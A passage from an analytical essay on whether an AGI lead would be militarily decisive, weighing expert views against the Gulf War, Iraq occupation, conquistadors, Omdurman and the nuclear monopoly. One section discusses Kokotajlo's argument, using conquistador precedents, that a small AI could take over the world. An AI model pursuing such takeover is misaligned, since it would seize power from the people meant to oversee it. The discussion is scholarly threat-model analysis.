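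Weisiger also asserts that no message, however well worded, could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. Zweibelson's "phantasmal war" requires such persuasion to be possible. Weisiger's view fits experience with human propaganda better, but he gives no evidence about the limits of persuasion by an AI much more capable than people.

### Whether the lead would last

Dan Wang, who wrote *Breakneck*, a book comparing China with the United States, accepts that AI may be extremely powerful but doubts that one country would keep it to itself. Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang's annual letter for 2025 in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Wang says he is skeptical only of the decisive strategic advantage, and that his doubts come from studying how Chinese technology has developed. He writes that American reasoning models are more sophisticated, but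 that Chinese laboratories are doggedly pursuing them and are behind "not by years". If American laboratories built superintelligence, he thinks Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow, and the United States might lose its monopoly as it did with the atomic bomb.

Wang denies that one side's lead would last, but he makes an explicit exception for an advantage that is "decisive immediately". He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than a race, and he thinks winning that future depends on building more electric power, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI. He warns that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

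Roggeveen thinks the race for the atomic bomb mattered in the Second World War, because the war would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference during the Cold War. A short monopoly can be decisive for a country that is fighting for its survival and is willing to use the weapon, but it may matter much less in a long peacetime rivalry.

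The significance of a lead also depends on the speed of progress. The Cipher Brief piece puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at only two to three months. If progress were ten times faster than usual, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress in weapons, a gap that a rival could probably survive. If it were 100 times faster, the upper figure that Zweibelson takes from Amodei's essay, the same lead would equal 25 years. If the leader could build and field its new weapons before the rival caught up, that would be about the gap Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War.

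### Positions in between

Some analysts decline to choose between the two cases. In his Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) gives the view of the research organization RAND, drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. The five problems are "wonder weapons", systemic shifts in power, non-experts who can develop weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as agents in their own right, and international instability.

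Mitre asks what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. He thinks this could seriously disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" through a decisive wonder weapon that emerged suddenly. He says only that this might happen, and he doesn't identify any particular weapon as likely. A government can reasonably prepare for something it thinks improbable if the consequences would be serious enough, so Mitre's advice doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner being right.

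In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled forces. These preparations would be useful whether AGI arrived suddenly or gradually, and they would make a decisive advantage harder for anyone to get.

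*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI will arrive and sets out how it could shift the balance of power between the United States and China. According to a summary in Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), one of Stokes's central claims is that having AGI first would not automatically bring international supremacy, because a country would still have to turn the technology into economic growth, political influence and military advantage.

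Stokes identifies five channels:

- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- the risk of losing control of the systems
- wider political consequences

New weapons are only one of the five channels, and losing control could leave the leading country weaker than before. Stokes accepts that a gap could open and matter a great deal, but denies that it would be useful without further work. A country could also do well through one channel and badly through another. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that he sees no formal Chinese national goal of reaching AGI, but does see heavy investment in robotics and in AI that acts in the physical world. Those investments might help China use AI in production even if American models stayed ahead.

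### If the AI is superintelligent

Much of the skeptical case applies better to AI near human level than to superintelligence. Joshi's three uses involve systems that do familiar military jobs well, and Weisiger bases some of his expectations on the failures of current AI. Aschenbrenner could accept nearly all of this and reply that AI would soon move past that stage. In *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that superintelligence would transform the entire strategic landscape, but that it is not a given.

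According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, superintelligence could yield a weapon that overrides cyber defenses and disables an enemy's command systems. This possibility is an objection to Weisiger's argument about countermeasures. Ukrainians and Russians can counter each other's drones because both understand how drones work. A country facing a weapon based on science it didn't have might need years to develop a countermeasure, and the leader could have advanced further by then.

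Some of the objections do extend to superintelligence. Wang's explicitly does, and Weisiger's argument about random choice applies to any opponent that has to guess. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer, partly because nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions. More intelligence might produce better simulations, but an attacker would still risk losing its cities if they were wrong. Other work disputes Fearon's conclusion, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

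Claims that superintelligence would be decisive are also hard to test. No such system exists to examine, so almost any weapon can seem possible. Horowitz told ChinaTalk, while discussing claims about Chinese espionage against AI companies, that unfalsifiable threat arguments make him nervous, and the same worry applies here. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive could answer it by naming a specific task, such as tracking every missile submarine continuously for a month, and saying what evidence would show that no intelligence could do it.

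## What the wars against Iraq show

No war has been fought with superintelligence, but historians know a great deal about two wars in which a very advanced military fought a much less advanced one. Both were against Iraq, and people debating AGI often conflate them. In 1991 a large coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and then stopped. In 2003 a smaller force overthrew Saddam Hussein, and the United States then had to run the country. The 1991 war is good evidence about battlefield dominance but not about political control, because the coalition never tried to govern Iraq. The 2003 war tested both. Neither war tested disarming capability, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

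### Checking the 1991 figures

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had 63 ground divisions and about 750 combat aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm*. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air power research group, counts 900,000 Iraqi troops, which made the army the world's fourth largest. The United States and its allies assembled their forces over about six months. They bombed Iraq for more than five weeks from mid-January 1991, began a ground attack on February 24, and stopped about 100 hours later. President George H. W. Bush had demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, and the Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) describes the outcome as victory over the Iraqi army and the liberation of Kuwait.

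In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. The 292 deaths seem to be the American total, including accidents. *Operation Desert Storm*, a page of statistics on the war, lists 148 American battle deaths and 145 from other causes, or 293 in all. EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, gives 292 for the whole coalition but has almost the same breakdown, with 147 killed by enemy action and 145 other deaths. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240, 148 of them American.

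The ratio of 100 to one counts Iraqi tanks destroyed by bombing as well as those destroyed in tank battles. Biddle reports that bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks and that about 2,000 survived it, which implies that more than 1,800 were destroyed before the ground war began. For coalition losses, EncycloReader's figure of 31 includes tanks that were only disabled, while Biddle counts 15 lost. The battles were still extremely one-sided. The US VII Corps, which did the heaviest fighting, destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and lost no more than 36 armored vehicles of any kind to enemy fire.

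Aschenbrenner's more serious mistake is his claim that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Most of Iraq's army was not in the war zone, or existed only on paper. The US Air Force's official study of the air war, which Biddle cites, estimates that 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqi troops were in the war zone when the ground attack began, although other estimates run from 183,000 to 547,000. The coalition had 795,000 people, many of them in support roles, so it probably had far more people as well as better weapons.

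Nobody knows how many Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner puts the number of soldiers killed at 20,000 to 50,000, but the Pentagon's report to Congress included no figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Hails Gulf Victory but Admits Lapses*.

The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Biddle calculates that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its conquests of Poland and France. Even the closest published forecast of casualties was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Experts who knew both armies' equipment well could not predict the result a few months ahead, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions about war with AGI, whichever side they favor.

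### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle argues that the coalition lost so few people because technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Advanced weapons let skilled troops punish mistakes much more severely than earlier armies could, and the Iraqis made many mistakes. His main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in open desert.

On the afternoon of February 26, in a heavy sandstorm, three company-sized units of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The leading unit, under Captain H. R. McMaster, attacked at once with nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradley fighting vehicles. In about 40 minutes it destroyed 37 T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had, and 32 other armored vehicles. By the end of the fighting the Americans had destroyed 113 armored vehicles. Iraqi fire knocked out one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and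 the Americans apparently destroyed another of their vehicles by accident.

The Iraqis did fight. Some of their infantry let American vehicles drive past and then fired rockets at them from behind, and after dark the Iraqis counterattacked in waves. They also outnumbered the Americans, who attacked with 68 armored vehicles.

But the Guard had prepared badly. Its crews had parked their tanks behind mounds of loose sand instead of digging them into the ground. On a flat desert the mounds showed American gunners where to aim, and American shells passed through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. The Guard laid no systematic minefields and made little use of its artillery. Its forward observation posts gave no warning, so many crews took the first explosions for another air raid and ran to their shelters. In one sector the Americans had been in contact with the main Iraqi line for 18 minutes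 before they saw any return fire.

Better technology made each of these mistakes much more damaging. American thermal sights, which detect heat, could find a tank through the sandstorm at ranges where Iraqi gunners saw nothing, but they could not detect a tank below ground level. Weeks of bombing had also taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles, which would have mattered much less if someone had warned them in time that tanks were approaching.

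The Americans also had to be skilled enough to use these openings. They kept a tight formation on a long approach through the storm, and 85 percent of their 215 shots hit their targets.

Coalition units with older equipment also did well. Two US Marine divisions fought mainly in M60A1 tanks, a 1960s design that lacked the thermal sights and modern armor of the Army's M1A1s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. Lightly armored American and British vehicles also suffered very few losses in close combat. Better tanks don't guarantee success, either. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s fight mock battles against a highly skilled opponent with simulated T-72s, and almost always lose.

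The Marines' success suggests that a force doesn't need the newest equipment in every unit. But it doesn't show that a coalition with 1960s technology throughout would have done as well, and Biddle doesn't think it would have. The Marines fought under the same advanced aircraft as the rest of the coalition, and the Marine Corps estimates that most of the Iraqi armored vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time.

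### Fighting the battle again by computer

After the war, researchers reconstructed 73 Easting in enough detail to simulate it under different conditions. In these simulations, Biddle varied two American advantages, thermal sights and command of the air, and two Iraqi mistakes, poor positions and lack of warning. In the last case, the American formation also straggles, as a badly trained unit's might.

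| Case | American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fought | Sights and air | Positions and warning | 2 |
| A | Sights and air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| B | Sights and air | Warning only | 5 |
| C | Sights and air | Positions only | About 2 |
| D | Air only | Positions only | 39 |
| E | Air only | Positions and warning | 16 |
| F | Neither | Positions and warning | 40 |
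| G | Sights and air, poor formation | Positions and warning | More than 25 |

In case A the Americans have all their technology and lose more than 70 percent of their vehicles, while Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. In case F the Iraqis make both mistakes but still inflict heavy losses, because the American technology is worse. Correcting one Iraqi mistake makes little difference when the Americans have all their advantages, but if they have no thermal sights, the same correction raises American losses from 16 to 39. Adding up the separate effects of technology and skill would not give these results.

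The Iraqi force in Case A is close to an American-quality army with Iraqi equipment, because the computer model gave Iraqi crews American levels of skill at everything except the two mistakes, and Case A removes those. Biddle says the real Guard would have needed sweeping reforms to fight like that. The simulated Americans also follow their historical routes however badly the battle is going. McMaster told Biddle he would have planned the attack the same way under the altered conditions, but a commander who had just lost ten tanks might well stop and call for air support. The figure of almost 50 may therefore be too high. The US Army's own runs, which assumed that the Iraqis had dug shallower positions, gave results much closer to those for a partly improved defense.

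Even with these doubts, the simulations are evidence against predicting a war's outcome from a technology gap alone. The gap in weapons is the same in case A as in the real battle, but the result is completely different.

### Air power and other explanations

The most common explanation for the 1991 victory is air power. Air & Space Forces Magazine, published by an association that promotes air power, calls it "dominant and decisive" in the war. Some people went further and saw the start of a new kind of warfare. The historian Eliot Cohen noted in his 1994 essay *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (reposted by Omnilogy in 2020) that Russian officers had been writing about such a "military-technical revolution" for more than a decade.

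Bombing did a lot of damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*, the official study credited it with destroying most of Iraq's anti-aircraft defenses, much of its command system and a large share of its tanks, and with drastically weakening morale. The newspaper added that the United States had committed a very large fraction of its air power to this one war.

Biddle replies that too many Iraqis survived the bombing for it to explain the coalition's low losses. Air attacks destroyed less than 24 percent of the Republican Guard's tanks. By his most cautious estimate, 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armored vehicles remained to resist the ground attack. If they had been as effective as the Arab armies of 1967, they would have destroyed about 160 coalition armored vehicles, but the actual number was about 40.

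In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001), the political scientist Daryl Press goes further and calls air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. He credits American and British ground troops, who were far better trained and equipped than the Iraqis, and says that Iraq invaded Kuwait at a bad time. The Cold War was ending, so VII Corps could move to the desert from Germany, where it had been facing the Soviet army.

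*Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a post on the blog Defense Statecraft, describes the five tests behind Press's conclusion. He asks whether bombing had crippled the Iraqis' movement, command, supply, morale or numbers before the ground war, and answers no each time. The post argues against this that losing about 40 percent of its armored vehicles must have hurt an already outclassed army, and that the conscripts at the border, who had probably suffered the worst of the bombing, fled or surrendered in large numbers. Baghdad announced its withdrawal from Kuwait at the end of the second day of the ground war, before the main battles with the Guard.

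These objections seem strong enough to cast doubt on the "nor necessary" claim. Biddle's simulations also suggest that air power mattered, though mostly indirectly. In simulations where the Americans had no thermal sights and the Iraqis made both mistakes, American losses rose from 16 vehicles to 40 when the Americans also lacked command of the air.

Press and Biddle also disagree about whether the coalition needed both technology and skill. Press argued in 1997 that either alone would have been enough. At Burqan, Marines with older weapons repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which he took to show that skill was enough. At Wadi al Batin, he wrote, Iraqi shells failed to penetrate the M1A1 tank's armor even at very close range, so technology was enough too.

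Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, answers that Burqan is a poor test because defending is easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al Batin, he says, at least 76 T-72s scored only four to 11 hits at point-blank range, yet the Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s. This suggests better gunners could have done much more damage.

Press and Biddle are partly answering different questions. Press asks why the coalition won so easily, while Biddle asks why its loss rate was so much lower than in earlier one-sided victories. Israel's loss rate in 1967 was more than ten times higher, but most people would still call that victory decisive. Even if Biddle is right that the coalition's unprecedentedly low losses depended on Iraqi incompetence, a large technology gap might still be enough to win quickly with losses that most governments would accept. This makes Aschenbrenner's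 argument more plausible than Biddle's thesis might suggest, though Press's two battles are weak evidence for it.

Lambeth (1993) argues in *Learning from the Persian Gulf War* that the war was less about technology than about setting clear goals, building a coalition and combining different kinds of forces. The Pentagon acknowledged in its own report that the United States had advantages it was unlikely to have again: near-unanimous support abroad, months to prepare without interference, and a barren battlefield that suited its weapons.

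### The invasion of 2003

The 1991 victory gave the coalition very little control inside Iraq. The ceasefire let Saddam keep flying armed helicopters, and he used them to crush a Shia uprising in the south. According to a U.S. Air Force history, his forces killed an estimated 20,000 people there before turning on the Kurds in the north. For the next decade the United States and its allies tried to contain him with sanctions, weapons inspections and no-fly zones.

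By 2003 Iraq was a much weaker opponent than it had been in 1991. It had never replaced most of the equipment it lost that year, and sanctions stopped it from buying modern weapons and made spare parts scarce. American aircraft had patrolled parts of its airspace for almost 12 years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a systematic but undeclared air campaign was already at its peak when the war officially began, and it prepared the way for the quick victory. Saddam also weakened his own forces because he feared a coup at least as much as an invasion. He promoted officers for their loyalty, divided his troops among rival organizations and made it hard for commanders to coordinate.

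Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the ground force that invaded on March 20, 2003, was half the size of the one in 1991 and had a single tank-heavy division. Iraq had roughly 400,000 troops on paper. Barry McCaffrey, a retired general who had fought in 1991, thought the attack needed at least two heavy divisions and an armored cavalry regiment, but Baghdad fell on April 9. By May 1, when President George W. Bush declared major combat over, about 140 American and 33 British service members had died. Estimates of Iraqi military deaths run from several thousand to more than 10,000.

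The aims were much more ambitious than in 1991. The United States wanted to remove Saddam's government, replace it with a friendly democracy, and eliminate chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs that turned out not to be active. It achieved the first aim in three weeks.

A smaller force achieved more in the 2003 invasion than in the 1991 war, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from better technology and how much from a weaker Iraq. The invasion is therefore not clearly stronger proof of what technology can do, though it is sometimes taken that way. Coalition weapons had improved, and guided bombs were much more common. But the United States and its allies had also blockaded Iraq and patrolled its skies for 12 years, which gave them much of what they needed to win before the invasion began. No country would have that kind of control over China at the start of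 a race for AGI.

### The occupation

The invading force was large enough to take Baghdad but too small to keep order there. Looting began almost at once. In May 2003 the occupation authorities dissolved the Iraqi army, which left hundreds of thousands of trained soldiers without pay. An insurgency grew over the following months, and by 2006 Iraq was in a sectarian civil war. The United States increased its force in Iraq to about 170,000 troops in 2007, and violence then fell sharply, partly because many Sunni fighters had changed sides.

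Almost 4,500 American troops had died by the time the United States withdrew in December 2011. About 30 times as many died after the declared end of major combat as before it. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently. The United States had spent roughly $800 billion on the war, and estimates that include veterans' care and interest are much higher.

The political result was mixed. Saddam's government never returned to power, and Iraq has held competitive elections since 2005. But parties close to Iran gained great influence, which the United States had not wanted. In 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, and American forces returned to help fight it.

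The United States dominated the battlefield throughout these years. No insurgent group could have held a position against an American armored brigade, so insurgents rarely tried. They hid among civilians and attacked with cheap roadside bombs. Satellites and stealth bombers were of limited use against fighters whom soldiers could not tell from civilians.

Some of the worst decisions were avoidable, so this record doesn't show that occupations must fail. Different leaders might have kept the Iraqi army together or sent more troops. The success of 1991 may have contributed to the poor planning. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) argues that American military prowess in that war reinforced a neglect of diplomacy, irregular warfare and governance. Someone who expects AGI to bring robotic police and near-total surveillance could also say that the occupiers lacked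 exactly these tools. Evidence from Iraq can't refute that prediction, but it does show that a government can have overwhelming military superiority for more than eight years and still fail to get much of what it fought for.

### Testing the comparison against China

China has more than 600 nuclear warheads by most estimates, which is its clearest difference from Iraq. The coalition could mass its army next to Iraq and bomb Baghdad without risking an American city, but a war with China would put American cities at risk.

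Industry is almost as important. Iraq imported its tanks and aircraft, so an embargo was enough to stop it from replacing them. China accounts for nearly 30 percent of the world's manufacturing and builds more than half of its new commercial ships. Aschenbrenner also writes in *Situational Awareness* that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thinks it could build the largest computing clusters faster than the United States. Nothing in the Gulf War supports his prediction about robot factories.

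Geography is less clearly in China's favor. A ground invasion would face mountains, forests and enormous cities, where attackers could seldom see as far as American gunners did at 73 Easting. But the most likely war is over Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, and the sea is even more open than the desert. A fleet crossing the strait would have few places to hide from good sensors. American aircraft carriers would be exposed too, and the United States would be fighting thousands of miles from home.

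If Biddle is right, the skill of China's armed forces matters as much as their equipment. He suggests that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between armies of equal skill. Outsiders have little evidence of China's skill, because it has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its exercises may hide weaknesses like those of the Republican Guard, or it may have no such weaknesses. Biddle complained in 1996 that almost nobody studied military skill systematically, although experts put great effort into measuring weapons.

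AI could also make human skill less important, as guidance software has already done for Ukrainian drone operators. If that happened in other kinds of fighting, a badly trained army with good AI might avoid many of the mistakes that ruined the Iraqis. Such systems would help whichever side fielded them, and might help the less skilled side more.

China is also unlikely to give an attacker six months to prepare. Saddam let the coalition unload its tanks in Saudi ports and move into position. China has missiles that can reach American bases across the western Pacific, and it would have good reason to use them early in a war. It has also had more than 30 years to study the coalition's methods. RealClearHistory notes that rival powers responded to the 1991 war by looking for American vulnerabilities they could exploit asymmetrically.

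### If the gap were larger

Aschenbrenner could accept all these differences and still argue that they mattered only because the technological gap in 1991 was modest. The T-72 entered Soviet service in the early 1970s and the M1A1 entered American service in the mid-1980s, so the two tanks were little more than a decade apart. Even the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner claims for the whole force is short compared with a century of progress. A well-dug position protected a tank in 1991 because shells could not penetrate thick earth and sights could not detect it below ground. A weapon that could do both would remove that protection, however skilled the crew. Biddle warns that future weapons might change battle so much that his conclusions no longer hold.

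His simulations give this reply some support. The Iraqis could make both mistakes and still inflict heavy losses on attackers without thermal sights or command of the air, but one mistake ruined them against the full American force. If that trend continued, a sufficiently advanced attacker could exploit errors so small that every human army makes them, and even an army as skilled as the Americans of 1991 would be vulnerable. However, the trend comes from a few runs of one battle, and nobody knows how far it extends.

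The reply also creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. If a competent opponent could survive a gap the size of the one in 1991, the argument requires a much larger gap, and the Gulf War is no longer evidence for it. With an acceleration factor of ten, a side would need a ten-year lead to get a century ahead. With a one-year lead, it would need a factor of 100.

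## Other wars between unequal sides

Some earlier wars had a much wider gap in weapons than the Gulf War. In a few, the stronger side ruled the loser for generations, and in others it eventually withdrew. To learn from each case, it helps to know how large the gap was, how long it lasted, what the stronger side gained, and what besides technology explains the result.

### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo (2020) connected the conquest of Mexico to AI before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang did. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, published five years before *AI 2027*, makes a detailed argument from the conquest. Kokotajlo wanted to know whether a small AI could take over the world, but the argument could also apply to a state. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had better technology and strategy than their enemies, though not that much better, and that this was enough to win.

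Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but in 1520 the city rose against him and he fought his way out with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed many people on all sides before he attacked again in May 1521. This time he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats, and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city.

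Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a plague and a civil war. He captured the emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors, one of whom, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements before his revolt failed. Spain did not gain complete control until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived.

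One objection is that these conquests owed much to disease. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption" for this reason, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. His best answer is a third case, that of Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. No plague or civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. But he wanted only ports, which he could supply and defend from the sea, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed, so the Red Sea route stayed open to his rivals. His campaign is therefore weak evidence that a small force could subdue a whole empire without help from disease.

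Local allies are a harder problem for the comparison. Kokotajlo accepts that they were crucial, but he counts winning them as part of the conquistadors' skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training in its use would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spanish also had diplomatic cunning, learned in earlier conquests, though he calls this a non-expert guess. His view seems plausible, but the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades and had their own reasons to join him. The fall of Tenochtitlan looks at least partly like a regional revolt that left well-armed foreigners in power.

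That makes it a poor example of one state overpowering another by technology alone, though Hendrycks and colleagues use it as one. It is a better precedent for a state using AI to find and recruit factions inside its rival.

The conquistadors failed more often than Kokotajlo allows. He also denies that they had many failures and only a few successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast, and only four survived. The Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns in southern Chile after 1598 and kept their independence for more than two centuries.

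### Omdurman

The Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, comes closest to showing the effect of weapons alone. On September 2, 1898, about 50,000 soldiers of the Khalifa, who ruled an Islamic state there, attacked a British and Egyptian army about half that size under Herbert Kitchener. Many of the Khalifa's men carried spears and swords, and most of their rifles were old. Kitchener's army had magazine rifles, modern artillery, gunboats on the Nile and more than 40 Maxim machine guns. By noon, more than 10,000 of the Khalifa's soldiers and 48 of Kitchener's were dead, a ratio of more than 200 to one.

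Even here, victory depended on more than weapons. Kitchener spent more than two years advancing into Sudan and built a railway across the desert to supply his army. The Khalifa attacked over open ground in daylight, although some of his commanders had wanted to attack at night, when machine guns would have been much less useful. In 1883 the Khalifa's movement had destroyed a better-armed but badly trained Egyptian army of about 10,000 men. A weaker country could also close the gap by buying weapons. The Ethiopian army that defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 was much larger than the Italian force, and many of its soldiers carried modern rifles imported from Europe.

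Omdurman also brought lasting political control. Britain and Egypt formally governed Sudan together from 1899 until its independence in 1956, though Britain was in charge. This long rule supports Aschenbrenner's argument better than anything that happened in Iraq. The British governed cheaply through local leaders, and their opponents had no good source of modern arms. Conquerors in the second half of the twentieth century seldom had either advantage for long.

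### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest case to one state having sole control of a new kind of weapon, and the lead was longer than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

The American nuclear monopoly was much less formidable than it sounds. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, puts the American stockpile at two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams together could prepare two a day, so preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay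 took over Strategic Air Command late in 1948, he ordered a practice attack in which no crew hit its target and the typical miss was almost two miles.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilizing. In November 1948, American policymakers estimated that it could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American plans called for a retreat, then a slow atomic bombing campaign while the United States raised a large army. The planners did not expect the bombs alone to defeat the Soviet Union.

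The United States got little from the Soviet Union by having the atomic bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more cooperative about Eastern Europe, but the first postwar meeting of foreign ministers, in London in September 1945, ended without agreement. The Soviet Union also rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that would have stopped the Soviets from building their own bomb. By the end of 1948, communist governments ruled most of Eastern Europe.

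The United States had more success refusing Soviet demands. In August 1945, Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan, but he dropped the matter when President Truman said no. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date of March 2, 1946, but were gone by May. That summer, the Soviet Union asked for control over the Turkish Straits and gave up when Turkey refused. On June 24, 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the Western-occupied parts of Berlin. When the United States and its allies supplied the city by air, Soviet forces did not try to stop the planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

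Avey attributes some of this caution to the monopoly, because Soviet leaders privately feared a nuclear strike if war came. He concedes that there is little direct evidence that they considered that risk when they made their decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union was also recovering from an extremely destructive war, which was reason enough to avoid another.

### Threats by nuclear states

In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this pattern is general. They analyze 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behavior or gave something up. According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time and states without them 32 percent. Nuclear states whose target had no nuclear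 weapons succeeded 16 percent of the time.

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing a disputed city or territory because they may destroy it. Using them would bring a severe international backlash. And a state making a demand rarely has enough at stake to accept that backlash, though a state defending its survival might. They count the 1991 ultimatum to Iraq as a failure because the coalition had to fight to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The success rates therefore measure how often threats worked, not who would have won a war.

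Other scholars dispute how much the rates mean. The political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical in which strong states demand 90 percent of what is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both get their way half the time. The success rates are equal, but the strong states gain three times as much. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews, points out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may bias the comparison. The result also rests on only ten successes by nuclear states, so reclassifying a few crises could change it noticeably.

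Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that nuclear superiority does help in crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann reject this conclusion, partly because such studies use older data that count the Congo hostage crisis of 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither country had threatened the other.

The most useful criticism for thinking about AGI comes from Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. A state that already knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can stay out of a confrontation it expects to lose. The states that go ahead anyway tend to be well matched in capability and commitment, so the results are mixed. But when a threat takes its target by surprise, the target has not allowed for the other side's arsenal before the crisis begins. In an earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found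 that nuclear threats worked 30 percent of the time overall. They argued that a large nuclear advantage should improve the chance of success when the threat is a surprise, as it would be if a state had secretly developed new weapons with AGI.

The nuclear record is an imperfect guide to AI in two other ways. AI-designed drones could in principle seize an object or disable a single building, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's first reason would not apply to them, and their second would apply less. The atomic bomb also did not speed up the design or production of other weapons, which is the main effect Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence. Still, the years from 1945 to 1949 show that a country can have a revolutionary weapon without having enough of it, or enough desire to use it, to change its main rival's policies.

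### Vietnam, Afghanistan and the weaker side

Since 1945, strong states have often lost wars despite winning most of the battles. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked for an explanation in wars fought since 1800. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved total was still at least five times the weaker side's.

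In a 2005 book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft reports that the strong side won 71.5 percent of 200 such wars. The share fell from 88.2 percent in 1800–49 to 79.5 percent in 1850–99, 65.1 percent in 1900–49 and 48.8 percent in 1950–99.

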